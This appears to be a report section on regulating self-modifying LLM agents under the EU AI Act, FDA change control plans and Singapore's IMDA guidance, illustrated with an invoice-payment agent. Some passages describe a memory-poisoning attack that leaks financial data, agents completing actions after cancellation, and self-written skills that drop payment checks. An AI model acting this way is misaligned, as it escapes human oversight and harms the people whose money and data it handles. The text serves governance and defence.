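Delaying an agent's actions means fewer of them have to be corrected later. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which holding external actions until they were checked reduced irreversible mistakes. The invoice company could hold each night's payments until nine the next morning. If the finance department found a fault before then, it could cancel the payments.

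## Legal rules for systems that change after release

Regulators usually approve a product based on tests and assume that customers will use the version that passed. A self-evolving agent soon differs from that version because each new skill changes it. Reassessing the agent for every new skill would make self-evolution impractical, but without further assessment the original approval would soon mean little. The European Union and the United States have adopted similar compromises that let developers make certain changes without a new approval if they described them in advance.

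### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of June 13, 2024*) places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I and systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness. Before release, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, logging and human oversight.

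The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- It happens after the system's release.
- It was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

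Article 43(4) adds a rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that description to be detailed and to explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

Suppose a recruitment agent revises its own skill for reading CVs. The provider could state in advance that the agent may change how it extracts an applicant's work history, and set a maximum error rate and a test for each revision. A revision within those bounds would need no new assessment. If the agent began using estimates of applicants' ages in its ranking, the provider would have to assess it again. The EU AI Act also requires providers of learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs become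 input for later decisions, which could happen if the agent learned from its own past rankings.

In most cases, nobody outside the company has to check the plan before release. Under the AI Act, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, and only some biometric systems in that annex involve outside assessors. A provider could therefore write a vague plan and approve it, at least until a regulator asked to see the documentation.

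### Logs and human oversight

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification. For a self-evolving agent, this probably means recording changes to its skills as well as the actions it takes. Provenance records would meet much of that need.

Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Some agent software would not meet this requirement with its default settings. OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, and Hermes Agent's ledger of skill changes can lose its oldest entries.

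Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which is closely related to approval fatigue. A stop button that only prevents the next scheduled run would probably not be enough, because Khan found that some agents complete actions after a cancellation.

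Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This suspension is a legal form of quarantine, but it is triggered by a judgment about risk rather than a fixed number of failures.

### Application dates after the 2026 amendments

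The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws listed in Annex I. The amendments did not change the definition of substantial modification or the rule for learning systems.

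A system released before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Other units of the same type and model can also stay on the market under the old rules as long as the design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

This exemption fits self-evolving agents badly. A recruitment agent released in November 2027 could write a skill the following spring that changes how it ranks applicants. If that counts as a significant change of design, the agent would lose the exemption. Its provider could not easily rely on Article 43(4), because an agent released under the old rules may never have had a conformity assessment in which the provider could have specified changes in advance.

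The amendments name agents only in a list of codes that describes the expertise of outside assessors. Code AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI" but creates no separate duties for agents. More practical help should come from guidance on monitoring systems after release, which the European Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that uses AI. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed it to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without submitting the device for review again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but it explains what reviewers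 expect.

A plan has three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, and states whether software or people will put them into effect and whether every device will receive the same change.
2. **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass mark in advance.
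3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and what they do in total.

The plan for a hypothetical program that marks possible fractures in X-rays could allow retraining on images from new scanner models. The protocol would reserve some images for testing and set the minimum share of real fractures that the new version must find. The impact assessment would consider whether retraining could make the program worse on images from old scanners, so the protocol would test it on images from both old and new ones. The manufacturer would need a new submission to add tumour detection, because that would change what the device is for.

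The impact assessment covers small losses that add up and conflicts between individually harmless changes, two problems that gates often miss. The FDA's procedure also lets an outside reviewer reject a plan before anyone uses it, whereas the provider of a recruitment agent in the EU would assess its own plan.

The FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. This suits retraining, because the manufacturer knows in advance what the new model will do and how to measure it, but it is less suited to an agent that writes a skill only after meeting an unexpected problem.

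### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published some of the most detailed official advice on agents. Its *Case Study* (2026), dated 14 May, covers the responsible use of OpenClaw. It describes practices that users "can consider adopting", so it creates no legal duties. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) drew attention to the case study two weeks later in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

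Several of the practices apply directly to agents that change themselves. IMDA recommends keeping the kill switch, network limits and logging in a separate system that the agent cannot reach or modify. It also prefers approval steps built into the software to instructions in a prompt, which the agent may bypass or forget. Before release, operators should test the limits by asking the agent to do things it is not allowed to do.

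After a compromise or unusual behaviour, IMDA recommends restoring the agent's environment to a known-good version. It warns that a restart alone may not be enough and that stored memory and connected services may also need attention. In one of its examples, an attacker plants an instruction in the agent's memory to gather financial data in one place, and later plants another to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Together, they leak the data when the agent next prepares a financial report. Each instruction looks reasonable alone, so a reviewer who approved memory entries one at a time could accept both.

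For self-modification, the most relevant advice is in version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which added recommendations on managing changes. An organisation should decide in advance what triggers a review, such as a new model version, a modified tool, a change in the business or a decline in performance. It should then match the review to the risk:

- Minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, can have a lighter review.
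- Material changes, such as a new model version or more autonomy, may need a full review.
- Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

The example of a prompt refinement could mislead an operator whose agent writes its own instructions. A new skill and a revised prompt are both text, but a skill that tells the agent to stop confirming new bank accounts would give it more autonomy and affect payments. The operator should therefore classify each change by its effect and not let the agent choose the category.

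The framework also recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions such as payments, keeping logs that nobody can delete, and refusing an action by default when the approver cannot be reached. Under the last recommendation, the invoice agent's large payments should wait when its approval requests time out at night.

Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that the French data protection authority has published a note on agents and personal data, and that the British and Spanish authorities have also commented.

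### Three changes to the invoice agent

The company could voluntarily use a plan of this kind for the invoice agent, although the agent is not a medical device and paying suppliers is not among the high-risk purposes in the AI Act. The plan would sort possible changes into those the agent may make by itself, those that need separate testing, and those that require a new assessment of the whole agent.

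| Change | Treatment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A revised procedure for reading invoices | Permitted within stated bounds | The replay gate |
| A tool that converts currencies | Tested separately before use | A person, after the tests |
| A payment limit of 20,000 euros instead of 5,000 | Newly assessed | The company's management |

The entry for the reading procedure might look like this:

```
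Change:          Revise the skill "Read a supplier invoice"
May change:      How the agent finds and reads names, dates and amounts
May not change:  The fields it returns, its tools, its permissions,
                 the purchase-order check
Must pass:       The failed invoices that prompted the change, and every
                 stored invoice that the current version reads correctly
If it fails:     Keep the current version and record the failure
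Full recheck:    Compare the agent with the original after 20 changes
```

The correction for continental number formats fits this entry because the agent still returns the supplier, due date and total, and gains no new control over money. A revision with an added instruction to skip the purchase-order check would not fit it, even if the revision passed every test.

The currency tool needs separate testing because it adds a connection to an outside service. The company's plan could allow such tools if they only read information. The company would test whether the tool returns correct rates, what the agent does when the service is down, and whether the connection can send out invoice data. A tool that could make payments through a second bank would need a new assessment.

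The higher payment limit would remove the finance manager's check from most of the payments that now need it. If the agent were a high-risk system, that would weaken its human oversight and probably count as a substantial modification. The AI Act does not prevent a provider from planning such an increase in advance, but the provider would have to show at the first assessment that oversight would still be adequate with a 20,000 euro limit.

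IMDA's framework describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, uses hardware to limit the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director must issue a new digital credential that lists the records the agent may use and the maximum bank transfer. A secure part of the hardware blocks anything outside those terms, so the agent cannot raise the limit by rewriting a skill. This is the company's own account, and the framework gives no test results for it.

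### Skills that nobody foresaw

The AI Act does not mention agents that write their own skills. The European Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, and regulators will have to apply the definition to particular systems. The Commission's AI Office will supervise many agents whose developer also made the underlying model. The answers to the following questions are analysis of the text, not rulings.

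It is unclear how precisely a provider must describe a change. A plan that allowed "any skill that improves performance" would exempt almost everything, which is unlikely to be the purpose of a rule that requires a detailed description. But a provider cannot list the exact skills in advance, because the agent writes them in response to later events. The most defensible reading seems to be that the plan must state what skills may affect, what they must never affect and which tests they must pass. The invoice company's entry follows this approach, though a regulator might want it narrower.

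It is also uncertain whether an agent that writes skills counts as continuing to learn, because the model's weights stay the same and only the text around it changes. The Act's introduction describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which would cover a revised skill. Even if a regulator disagreed, the provider could argue that it foresaw the change at the initial assessment, and the definition of substantial modification excludes foreseen changes for every kind of system.

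Responsibility is harder to settle when an agent changes while a customer is using it. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. But an agent might write a harmful skill while working for a deployer, using a skill-writing feature that the original provider built. The deployer supplied the tasks and may have turned off approval. The European Union now requires the original provider to give a new provider technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, but this requirement does not determine which of them made the change.

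Gradual change is the most difficult case. The definition refers to a single change, and each of 20 new skills might not affect compliance on its own, even if together they made the recruitment agent reject far more qualified applicants. A provider would be safer treating a failed comparison with the originally assessed version as a reason for a new assessment, even if no single skill caused the failure.
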